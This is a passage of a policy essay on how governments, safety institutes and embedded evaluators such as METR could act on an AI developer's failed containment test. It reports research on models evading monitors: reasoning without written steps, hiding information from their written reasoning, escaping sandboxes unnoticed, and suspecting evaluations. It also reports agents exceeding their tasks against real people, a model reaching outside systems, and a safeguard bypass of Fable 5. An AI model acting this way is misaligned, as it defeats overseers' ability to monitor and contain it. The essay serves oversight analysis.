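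Large developers will pay a levy to cover the cost of New York's new office, so the office won't have to compete with schools and roads for that part of its funding. Fees can make a regulator dependent on the companies it oversees when those companies can choose their regulator. The US Office of Thrift Supervision was funded by fees from banks that could switch to another regulator, and it had a reputation for leniency before Congress abolished it after the 2008 financial crisis. An AI developer can't switch regulators to avoid New York's levy unless it stops developing, deploying or operating its models in the state.

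California enacted SB 813 in 2026 to bring in private expertise. The law sets up a framework for independent verification organisations to assess AI models. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that under most such schemes the developer chooses and pays its assessor, which gives the assessor a reason to be lenient. This is a milder form of Boeing's problem. The state could reduce it by assigning assessors itself and paying them from a levy like New York's.

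Either regulator could help the safety chief without understanding every model in advance. For her case, it would need two or three people who have run containment tests themselves and have the authority to see the logs that week and call someone who can order a delay. Brussels has the legal authority for most of this, although the research exemption may limit that authority before a release. The people with the most practice at running such tests for governments mostly work at public testing bodies, which can't order a company to do anything.

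## Government safety institutes

The two most important government safety institutes are Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and a smaller centre in the US Commerce Department. AISI's engineers run containment tests themselves, so they could probably tell whether the safety chief's failed test was realistic. But both institutes depend on companies for access to models, and both work for governments that want the AI industry to grow.

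### Two institutes and their five names

Britain founded AISI in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, within its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. By the end of 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 advanced systems. Its stated mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI. No statute created it, so it can't demand access to a model, inspect a company's offices or fine anyone.

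The American centre was also founded in 2023, as the US AI Safety Institute, and it has no statute of its own either. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that develops technical standards. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

Both governments dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names in 2025. In February Britain adopted the present name and said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks and weapons, not bias or free speech. In June the Commerce Department renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its new duties included protecting American companies from burdensome foreign regulation, which fits poorly with looking for faults in their products. By October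 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after President Trump's preferred term for AI.

The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. The administration hired one in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and NIST's director became acting head, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). An inspector general's office can also have vacancies, but a Commerce Secretary can't rewrite its mission.

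Companies give the institutes access under voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first American ones in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. The agreements let the American centre, CAISI, test models before release, in classified environments if necessary, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that CAISI renegotiated the earlier agreements to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directions and the administration's AI plan. The Secretary can therefore influence what CAISI asks of companies, and companies can refuse.

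### Testing whether a monitor would notice

AISI's recent work bears directly on the safety chief's dispute, in which her chief executive says that monitoring would catch any real escape. Developers often use one AI model to check another's actions and the reasoning it writes down as it plans. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) described what the institute had learned about such monitors by testing models before their release. In the accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) concluded that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

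凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a study that measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing down any steps, because a monitor can't read unwritten reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about six minutes for earlier models. In another experiment, the researchers told models to leave particular information out of their written reasoning. Newer models did this better than older ones, but they struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words.

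A third experiment came closest to the safety chief's test. The researchers asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, a closed computing environment, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the sandbox with the weakest protections, 45 per cent of attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. The figure for an unidentified model code-named DERWENT was 32 per cent.

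The 45 per cent figure excludes the 64 per cent of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try. If it refused equally often in every sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs in the weakest one (0.36 × 0.45). The version AISI tested had its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

The chief executive could still be right about his own company's monitoring, especially if the monitor reads the model's reasoning and the sandbox is strong. But AISI's results show that he needs evidence. An institute that had run this experiment would know to ask which monitor he meant, what it had access to and how often it had missed an escape, which few directors would think to ask without help.

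His other argument, that the test was unrealistic, is harder to settle. AISI reported that in one of the UK tests, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently in ordinary use, so even a good result may be weak evidence of how it behaves there.

AISI has had containment failures. In August 2026 it disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had gone well beyond their task and acted against real people. AISI had given the agents internet access to imitate a real attacker's tools. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, tightened internet controls and began monitoring tests as they ran. By 1 October it could resume most of its work. In another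 case, AISI accidentally gave a model an impossible task, and the model tried to reach the institute's systems by running code on an outside service (AISI).

Given these accidents, a company asked to hand over a dangerous model can reasonably want to know how AISI will contain it. The accidents don't disqualify AISI from judging a containment test, and they may have made its staff better at it.

### When a company says no

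AISI can do very little if a company refuses access. Leading developers agreed at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 to let governments test their models before release. Politico reported the following April that several still hadn't done so. In 2025, Google DeepMind gave AISI its Gemini 2.5 Pro model only after releasing it, according to Time magazine. Sixty British politicians complained that the company had broken a safety pledge, but AISI could not penalize it.

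*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), states that the institute is "not seeking to mandate requirements" and hopes to contribute to standards that the industry develops with it. AISI's survey of AI trends, published in December 2025, avoided policy recommendations, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

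Companies act on findings when the repair takes little effort. In 2025 the American centre found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. AISI's testers also reported that the time needed to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets round a model's safety rules across many subjects, rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models. The institute had been helping companies strengthen these defences, though the defences would presumably have improved somewhat without its help.

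Cases in which an institute's finding delayed a release are much harder to find. Neither government has announced one, and companies have little reason to. The closest case is Anthropic's Fable 5, which the US government forced off the market three days after its release.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, a less restricted version for a few trusted partners. Government testers had examined Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release, a person close to the company told Reuters (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest shareholders, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

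Amazon's warning went to Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic not to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone.

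Anthropic thought the danger was minor. It reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could reproduce the attack code. It still trained a new filter, which blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Four days later Lutnick announced that the government was withdrawing the controls, and Anthropic confirmed this (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026)).

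Both the government and the company acknowledged that a technical finding had kept a leading model off the market for almost three weeks. But Amazon made the finding, after government testers had reportedly approved the model. The American centre helped bring the model back. Anthropic wrote that the centre's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". The public had to take Anthropic's word for this, because the White House had by then told the centre to stop publishing its reviews.

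The order's legal basis was also doubtful. Lutnick relied on a 2018 export statute, but people usually use AI models over the internet without anyone exporting them, and experts told Reuters that export rules don't cover remote access. Anthropic complied and the department withdrew the order within weeks, which left the legal question open. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies hadn't reviewed the order and didn't need to, as S&P Global (2026) reported.

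Some observers suspected that the administration held a grudge. It had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year after the company refused to let the armed forces use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted that the government hadn't explained why it had singled out one developer. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official instead blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem.

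Members of Congress also have mixed motives for holding hearings, but they usually have to make their case in public, where the other party can answer it. Lutnick acted by private letter. If a company expects such letters to depend on its standing with the President, it may work harder on that relationship than on its containment tests.

### Who decides what the public sees

The American centre's position has become more political since then. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that officials had told the centre to pause its public reports while the administration carried out a new executive order on AI. On 30 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House to let the centre resume publishing, according to his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026).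 In November ABC News was still reporting that the centre had stopped publishing.

A senator would not need to make that request of an inspector general, because the agency head must forward an inspector general's reports to Congress. In *CAISI Letter*, Budd (2026) also made the commercial argument that more of the centre's research would strengthen competition among American AI developers, and cited its critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. An administration can publish such an evaluation without embarrassing anyone it wants to help.

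In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to two of the President's advisers. Supporters of the move think it could bring the centre more attention and money. Critics fear that the White House could tone down or withhold the centre's findings to please the industry. Both could happen, since a President interested in the centre can fund it and also tell it what to leave out.

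The administration prefers to rely on companies' promises. In September 2026 six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). By November the government hadn't said how it would check whether the companies were complying. The centre would be an obvious candidate to do this, but its staff would be checking an agreement that their President had negotiated and praised.

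AISI has more freedom to publish, and in December it reported embarrassing figures about a named Anthropic model. But its parent department also promotes the AI industry. On the day the government changed AISI's name, it announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using the company's AI in public services, and it signed a similar one with OpenAI that July. A minister who wants investment from a company may not welcome a public dispute between that company and his own testers. Parliament can question him, but his party normally has a majority there, so Parliament is less of a rival to the government than Congress can be to a President.

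The institute also has to protect its access, because companies can stop inviting it in. An inspector general doesn't have that worry about his agency. The institute didn't say who made DERWENT. There may be a good reason, such as an unannounced release, but the omission means readers can't avoid the model if they want to.

### Candour and compulsion

Defenders of voluntary access argue that companies tell an institute more than a law could make them tell a regulator. A statute can require a developer to hand over a model and certain documents, but it is harder to make an engineer say what worries her or suggest the test most likely to make the model fail. AISI's sandbox experiment used a pre-release model with its safeguards off, access that a company's lawyers might resist if the results could lead to a fine. After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic also promised government testers its own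 technical staff and computing power.

But companies can afford to be open with an institute partly because it can't stop them. Imagine that cooperation is worth $50 million to a developer in free testing and goodwill, and that a delayed release would cost it $1 billion. The developer gains from granting access only if

chance that access leads to a delay × $1 billion < $50 million

or, in other words, if that chance is below 5 per cent. An institute with no influence over releases never reaches this limit, so every developer can welcome it. As it gains influence, the developers with the most dangerous models have the strongest reason to shut it out. Fear of a scandal or of new laws would make refusal more costly and raise the limit, but the worst models would still be the likeliest to go untested.

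American aviation combines voluntary reporting with enforcement by giving the two jobs to different agencies. In 1975 the FAA invited pilots to report their own mistakes, but many didn't trust a regulator that could take away their licences. The next year NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports. NASA removes names before sharing what it learns, and the FAA usually waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. The scheme has collected more than two million reports, and the FAA has kept its power to inspect airlines and ground aircraft.

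Governments could divide the work in a similar way for AI. The institute would keep receiving candid information, while a separate regulator could require companies to submit their models for testing, a kind of power the EU's AI Office already has. A company would then lose nothing by being frank with the institute and couldn't avoid testing by refusing to deal with it.

Confidentiality would need limits, however. If the institute promised never to pass anything on, the safety chief's report would reach people who understood it but go no further. NASA's scheme excludes accidents and crimes from confidentiality, and the AI version could exclude containment failures on which management had overruled the safety chief. Companies might talk less freely about those failures, but that seems acceptable because these are the cases in which somebody outside most needs to act.

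### Taking the failed test to an institute

The safety chief in San Francisco can probably take her report to the American centre lawfully. The centre is an office of the Commerce Department, so it plausibly counts as one of the federal authorities SB 53 lets her report to. Federal trade secrets law also gives her immunity if she tells a government official in confidence and her only purpose is to report a suspected violation of law. She would meet that last condition most easily if the company had also breached its own safety framework, because that would violate SB 53.

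Neither protection clearly covers a report to AISI, since a British official is not an American authority. If she worked in London, British whistleblowing law might help. It makes disclosure easiest to bodies on an approved list, most of which are regulators. She would normally have to show that going to anyone else was reasonable. She has already raised the problem with her employer, which would count in her favour.

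She may not need to act as a whistleblower. If the company has given an institute early access to the model, her team probably already talks to the institute's testers, and she could ask the chief executive to let her tell them about the failed test. After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse. A model that escapes without any user's help doesn't clearly fit either category, so a company that made the same promise could keep it without reporting her test.

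An institute that already had the model could try to repeat the failure within the three weeks before release. If it succeeded, the chief executive would find it much harder to dismiss the result as a flaw in her method, but he could still release the model. AISI could warn a minister, but no British law gives ministers a clear power to hold back a model because it failed a containment test.

The American centre has a more powerful superior, Commerce Secretary Lutnick. In June he took a model off the market with one letter, so he could in principle act within the safety chief's deadline. He would have to be willing to act, and to stretch an export law to cover a model that its own developer couldn't contain. If the centre's advice raised the chance of understanding the safety chief's warning from 0.5 to 0.9, the chance of a response in the earlier invented example would rise from 0.09 to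 about 0.16, but it would be zero if the Secretary were unwilling to act.

The centre's engineers could then also go to Congress, because federal law protects a government employee's right to give it information. But another federal law makes it a crime for them to reveal a company's trade secrets without authorisation, so they would need to consult a lawyer before sending the test logs.

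## Outside evaluators working inside the companies

Government testers mostly examine models that companies choose to send them. Since September 2026, leading AI companies have promised to let private evaluators work inside their offices, where they can also see how managers respond to a warning. An embedded evaluator at the safety chief's company might learn of the failed containment test on the day it happened. But an evaluator, like the safety chief, can only report and recommend, so there would still be no one to play Congress's part.

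Additional watchdogs make a response more likely only if someone outside the company can act on their warnings. In the earlier invented example, an outside body had a 0.9 chance of receiving the safety chief's report, 0.5 of understanding it and 0.2 of acting. Suppose an evaluator independently sends the same warning, also with a 0.9 chance of arrival. The chance that at least one of the two arrives is 1 − (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.99. If the agreement of two experts also raises the chance of understanding to 0.7, the chance of a response rises from 0.09 to 0.99 × 0.7 × 0.2, or about 0.14.

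### Desks, laptops and a right to publish

In a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. He also committed Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators whether or not its competitors did. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks, though bank supervisors work for a regulator that can give orders.

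Dario Amodei offered evaluators desks, company laptops and ongoing access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Sam Altman then promised that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access, though the paper describes only Amodei's commitment as ongoing. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

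Anthropic began to carry out its promise in October. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work, and explained that outsiders with deep access could vouch for safety information the company couldn't publish. The team had six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

The October arrangement gave METR more control over what it publishes. For an evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 published on 1 September, METR (2026) drafted a summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company can't veto METR's conclusions under the new arrangement. Anthropic can still require METR to redact some sensitive information. Amodei's proposed rule would let a company remove material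 that is commercially sensitive, legally privileged, confidential to a third party or dangerous to security, but not a merely unfavourable finding.

METR takes no payment from Anthropic for this kind of work, though it says on its website that AI companies have given it access and free credits for using their models. Accenture, a consulting firm and Anthropic's other main embedded evaluator, has closer commercial ties to the company. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that the two companies each expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, and since December 2025 it has had a joint business with Anthropic to help clients use Claude.

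Anthropic's criteria require evaluators to hold no shares in the company they assess and not to depend on it financially or operationally. METR nearly meets the financial criteria, but it can't do the work without the company's cooperation. Accenture would find it harder to show that a damning report on Claude wouldn't hurt its own business. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation or what evaluators should be able to see.

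### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published its most ambitious assessment of Anthropic on 5 November. METR examined how much faster the company was improving its models and how much of that speedup came from AI doing the research. A company whose models help build their successors may have less time to notice a problem before the next model arrives.

The work began on 12 August, before Amodei made his promise, so it shows what deep access can achieve rather than how well the new terms work. METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to it for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The staff examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal measurements from training, and figures on computing power and staff numbers. Brinsa notes in *Twice as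 Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but that the access still exceeded METR's expectations. METR didn't ask to use the unreleased models.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate was for well-specified tasks, where a grader can tell whether the answer is right. The team wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times as fast. It attributed roughly 80 per cent of the increase to AI, but stressed how uncertain that share was.

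Outsiders can check only part of this. METR could publish an analysis which found that a combined benchmark score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable calculations gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. A sceptic could conclude from the public evidence that not much had changed, but the team's confidence rested partly on evidence it couldn't publish.

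METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, because a detailed account of how Anthropic speeds up its research could help competitors do the same, which would make the danger worse. METR could still tell readers where a redaction mattered, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Even so, it wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

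Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made those conclusions harder to check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, regretted that Anthropic had removed the analysis of what might slow progress down. He inferred that METR had seen a stronger case than it could publish. He may be right, but readers cannot tell whether the hidden evidence is strong or weak.

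METR was more useful as a check on something Anthropic had already told the public. In an August risk report, the company said AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR had read the private version, in which the company put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher than two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models had posed little risk of catastrophe in July, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Without someone who could compare the two versions, the public wouldn't have known how close the estimate was to two.

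On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic announced in an amended share filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold covers observed or expected acceleration. Anthropic relied on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, so it didn't have to concede that its current models had met the threshold.

METR probably influenced that decision, but Anthropic was under other pressure too. It was about to sell shares, and its lawyers would have worried about telling investors one thing while an outside evaluator with access to the private figures told them another. If so, METR's report mattered partly because securities law gave Anthropic a reason to take it seriously.

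### Where a disputed finding goes

In METR's first embedded assessment, in March 2026, one evaluator found several weaknesses in Anthropic's internal monitoring, and the company fixed at least one serious problem within a day. The assessment didn't test what happens when the two disagree. Charnock and colleagues note that METR's public account describes no formal process to follow if Anthropic had refused. The evaluator could presumably have complained to someone more senior, or published as much as the redaction rules allowed.

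Critics can therefore object that Anthropic is free to end METR's access, while METR has no authority over Anthropic. METR's record is a partial answer. In May, METR (2026) wrote publicly that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and criticised the report's use of a staff survey. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access. Anthropic would also look bad if it now removed evaluators it had invited so publicly.

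But METR's criticisms haven't yet stopped Anthropic from releasing a model. An evaluator who announced a week before a launch that the model was unsafe would be asking for much more than a better risk report. The company could respond by answering data requests more slowly or choosing a different evaluator for the next model, without expelling anyone.

A company that hosts outside evaluators can limit what they examine and publish. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. They had planned only two days, and OpenAI agreed to more. They couldn't question the model involved or examine all the infrastructure data directly, and OpenAI could redact almost anything that wasn't already public. They still produced a detailed report.

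Charnock and colleagues recommend a series of steps for serious findings:

1. The evaluators report to a named senior employee responsible for safety, who must oversee the company's response.
2. If the problem is especially serious or remains unresolved, they take it to the board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's safety committee or Anthropic's benefit trust.
3. If that fails, they take it to a government body, in a largely unredacted report.

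The paper suggests adding the third step as the practice matures, because companies may not volunteer for assessments that could end with a report to the government. It also recommends continuous access, a detailed public report at least every three months, and a published plan from the company explaining which recommendations it will follow.

The first step wouldn't help the safety chief, since she is probably the senior employee the evaluators would report to. She already agrees with them, and the chief executive has overruled her. The second step could help a great deal, because it would take the warning to directors who can delay the release. She wouldn't have to go over her superior's head, and the evaluators wouldn't be risking their jobs at the company by going to the directors. The evaluators should be able to go straight to the second step whenever management has overruled a safety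 objection.

For this to work, the evaluators first have to find out about the test. Staff may be guarded around them or move sensitive discussions to channels they can't see. The safety chief might tell them herself, if their agreement covers containment and allows her to. If the evaluators then went to the state, they would have less legal protection than she has, because California's SB 53 doesn't cover outsiders. Charnock and colleagues want access agreements to preserve evaluators' right to report serious dangers to the authorities and to protect them from retaliation.

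Evaluators can also adopt their own rules. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, bars staff from evaluating companies in which they have a financial interest. It also refuses work that would misrepresent its results, and shares sensitive information with as few people as practical. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, has published minimum conditions for embedded work, including full editorial control and no payments that depend on the result. These rules make an evaluator's conclusions more trustworthy, but they don't oblige a chief executive to delay a release.

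### Who pays the auditor

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much it can matter who pays an auditor. Some of the state's most polluting factories had to hire an outside auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state pollution board. The factories chose and paid the auditors.

Esther Duflo and three other economists worked with the pollution board to test an alternative, and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They divided 473 factories at random into two groups. In one group, factories went on choosing and paying their auditors as before. In the other, four things changed:

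- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers repeated some of the measurements to see whether the auditors had reported them accurately.
- In the second year, auditors earned more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, the auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in smoke, but repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that auditors were writing down whatever number would satisfy the board. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some auditors worked in both groups and were more honest in the reformed one, so the difference wasn't simply due to which auditors worked in each group.

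Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations in the reformed group compared with the other group, mostly because the dirtiest factories cut their emissions. This was a modest change, about a fifth of the typical difference between factories, but the researchers achieved it without changing the pollution limits or the penalties.

The auditors' incentives are easy to set out. An auditor who cares only about money gains from writing a soft report if

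extra chance of keeping the client × value of the client > chance of exposure × cost of exposure

Suppose a client is worth $20 million in future fees to its auditor, and a soft report raises the chance of keeping the client by 50 percentage points. The soft report then gains the auditor $10 million on average. If the chance of exposure is 10% and exposure would cost the auditor $50 million, the expected cost is only $5 million, so the auditor profits on average. Random assignment removes the gain because the client no longer chooses its auditor. Repeat checks that raised the chance of exposure to 25% would also remove the incentive, since the expected cost would rise to $12.5 million.

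Duflo and her colleagues changed the source of the money, the assignment, the checks and the bonus all at once, so their experiment can't show how much each contributed to the effect. The lesson also applies less directly to AI, because METR doesn't depend on fees from the companies and would stand to gain continued access rather than money. Measuring smoke twice is also easier than checking a judgement about how fast research is accelerating. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said of the METR team at Anthropic that expertise and repeatable tests mattered as well as access, EconoTimes reported. A containment test is one of the easier things to repeat, so a second evaluator could check whether the first had reported it honestly.

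Gujarat's auditors also reported to the pollution board, which could close a factory or have its electricity cut off, so honest readings gave owners a reason to worry. In a related experiment, published in 2018 as *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo and her colleagues arranged for the board to inspect some factories about twice as often. Inspectors found more violations, but average pollution barely changed. The board reserved its severe penalties for extreme polluters, and the extra inspections found few that it would have missed. Better or more frequent monitoring helped only where it changed the chance of a penalty.

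### Verifiers with a licence

A government could give private evaluators some authority by licensing them. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out a version of this in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). A government would decide what outcomes it wanted, such as an acceptable level of risk, and license private organisations to achieve them. Every developer would have to buy oversight from one of these organisations, which would write the detailed rules and check compliance. The government would audit the private regulators and withdraw the licence of any that performed badly.

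Hadfield and Clark argued that governments can't hire enough experts or rewrite their rules quickly enough to keep up with AI. Private regulators could pay competitive salaries and would have a commercial reason to invent better tests. The licence would also give them the authority METR lacks, because a developer that ignored its regulator would be breaking the law.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later worked on AI in the Trump White House, proposed a voluntary version in 2025. A developer that met a licensed body's standards would be protected from some lawsuits over harm its users caused, but it could choose to ignore the body and give up that protection. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification organisations, supported the same general idea in California's SB 813. An early draft of the bill would have given certified developers a defence in court if their models injured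 someone.

Under Hadfield and Clark's plan, the safety chief or an embedded evaluator could tell the private regulator about the failed test, and the regulator could forbid the release. Under Ball's plan, the regulator could threaten to withdraw the company's certificate, but the chief executive might well decide that $30 billion in value for shareholders was worth the extra risk of lawsuits.

The Institute for Law and AI's objection, that developers would choose and pay their own referees, applies to both. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that packaged mortgages into bonds could also choose which agency rated the bonds, and the agencies gave high ratings to many that later failed.

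The problem grows with the number of verifiers. If five verifiers each have an independent 0.7 chance of rejecting a dangerous model, the chance that all five reject it is 0.7⁵, or about 0.17. A developer that can keep asking until one says yes therefore has an 83 per cent chance of getting its certificate, compared with 30 per cent if there were only one verifier.

Defenders can reply that a government would notice if a verifier's clients kept having accidents, and would withdraw its licence. That works for frequent harms but poorly for a catastrophe, because a lenient verifier may have a perfect record until one happens. A developer should be able to avoid a verifier that is incompetent or careless with its secrets, but a state could allow this without letting the developer choose its own verifier. It could let the developer object to one for a stated reason and then assign another. It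 could also require verifiers to report every model they reject to the government, so that a developer couldn't quietly try the next verifier.

Illinois has the same weakness in a simpler form, because developers hire their own auditors. Charnock and colleagues cite SB 315, which requires large developers to have an outside auditor check every year whether they comply with the law.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the checker | Who pays | What the company risks by ignoring it |
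|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic, with METR's agreement | METR's donors, with free tokens from AI companies | Bad publicity |
| Gujarat's old system | The factory | The factory | Penalties, if the auditor reports the truth |
| Gujarat's experiment | Researchers, at random | A central fund | Penalties |
| Hadfield and Clark's plan | The developer, from a licensed list | The developer | Its legal right to operate |
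| Ball's plan | The developer, from a licensed list | The developer | Protection from some lawsuits |

No current arrangement for AI combines the independence of the auditors in the Gujarat experiment with the authority of Hadfield and Clark's regulators. A government could do so by licensing verifiers, assigning them to developers and paying them from a levy.

### Publication as an appeal to the public

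Until then, an embedded evaluator who can't persuade management or the board has to appeal to the public. Customers can leave, engineers can refuse to work for the company, and politicians can ask questions. Evaluators can also publish quickly. METR finished its work at Anthropic on 29 October and published a week later. At that speed, a determined evaluator could warn the public before the safety chief's three weeks were over, while a quarterly report would probably come too late.

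Evidence from restaurants suggests that publicity can change behaviour, though perhaps less than an early study indicated. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a letter grade from their latest hygiene inspection. The economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that hygiene scores rose, customers paid attention to the grades, and fewer people went to hospital with food poisoning. In 2019 Daniel Ho and two colleagues re-examined the hospital figures and attributed the apparent fall to a salmonella outbreak that had made the earlier years look worse.

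Restaurant customers also have a better reason to respond to a bad report than an AI company's customers do, because a diner who avoids a dirty kitchen protects herself. A business that stops using an AI model because it escaped from a test loses a useful product and remains almost as exposed to the next escape as everyone else. The people most likely to act on an evaluator's report are therefore those whose job is to protect others, such as regulators and legislators, along with employees who would rather not build something dangerous.

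Whoever plays Congress's part needs to know enough to answer the company's reply. If METR announced that it had serious concerns about a model but could not describe them, the chief executive could say that the evaluators had misunderstood an unrealistic test. Outsiders would then have to decide whom to believe without seeing the evidence that both sides had seen. OpenAI's directors left their staff with that choice in November 2023, and the staff sided with the chief executive.

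Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argued more broadly in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should show their evidence, because the science of losing control of AI is too immature for them simply to certify that a company is safe. If they publish their methods and data, other companies can copy what works, scientists with no stake in the industry can form their own views, and readers can judge the evaluators. A company would also find it harder to hire a friendly evaluator if everyone could see how little work had gone into the verdict.

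Readers could try to punish secrecy itself. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed why this can work. If buyers know that a seller has proof of a product's quality, they can assume the worst when he withholds it. Any seller whose product is better than the worst then has a reason to show his proof, and eventually only the sellers of the worst products stay silent. But the reasoning fails when honest sellers have other reasons to keep quiet. If nine of every ten redactions in evaluators' reports protect real trade secrets and one hides an embarrassment, a reader who assumes the worst will be wrong nine times out of ten. A company can therefore redact an embarrassment and expect readers to have little basis for assuming the worst.

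METR can state whether redactions affected its conclusions, which narrows the gap because readers can learn which omissions matter. Amodei's rule against removing unfavourable findings would narrow it further, but the safety chief's failed test could still fall within the categories of redaction Amodei permits. The test concerns an unreleased model, which is commercially sensitive, and a way out of a containment system, which is dangerous to publish.

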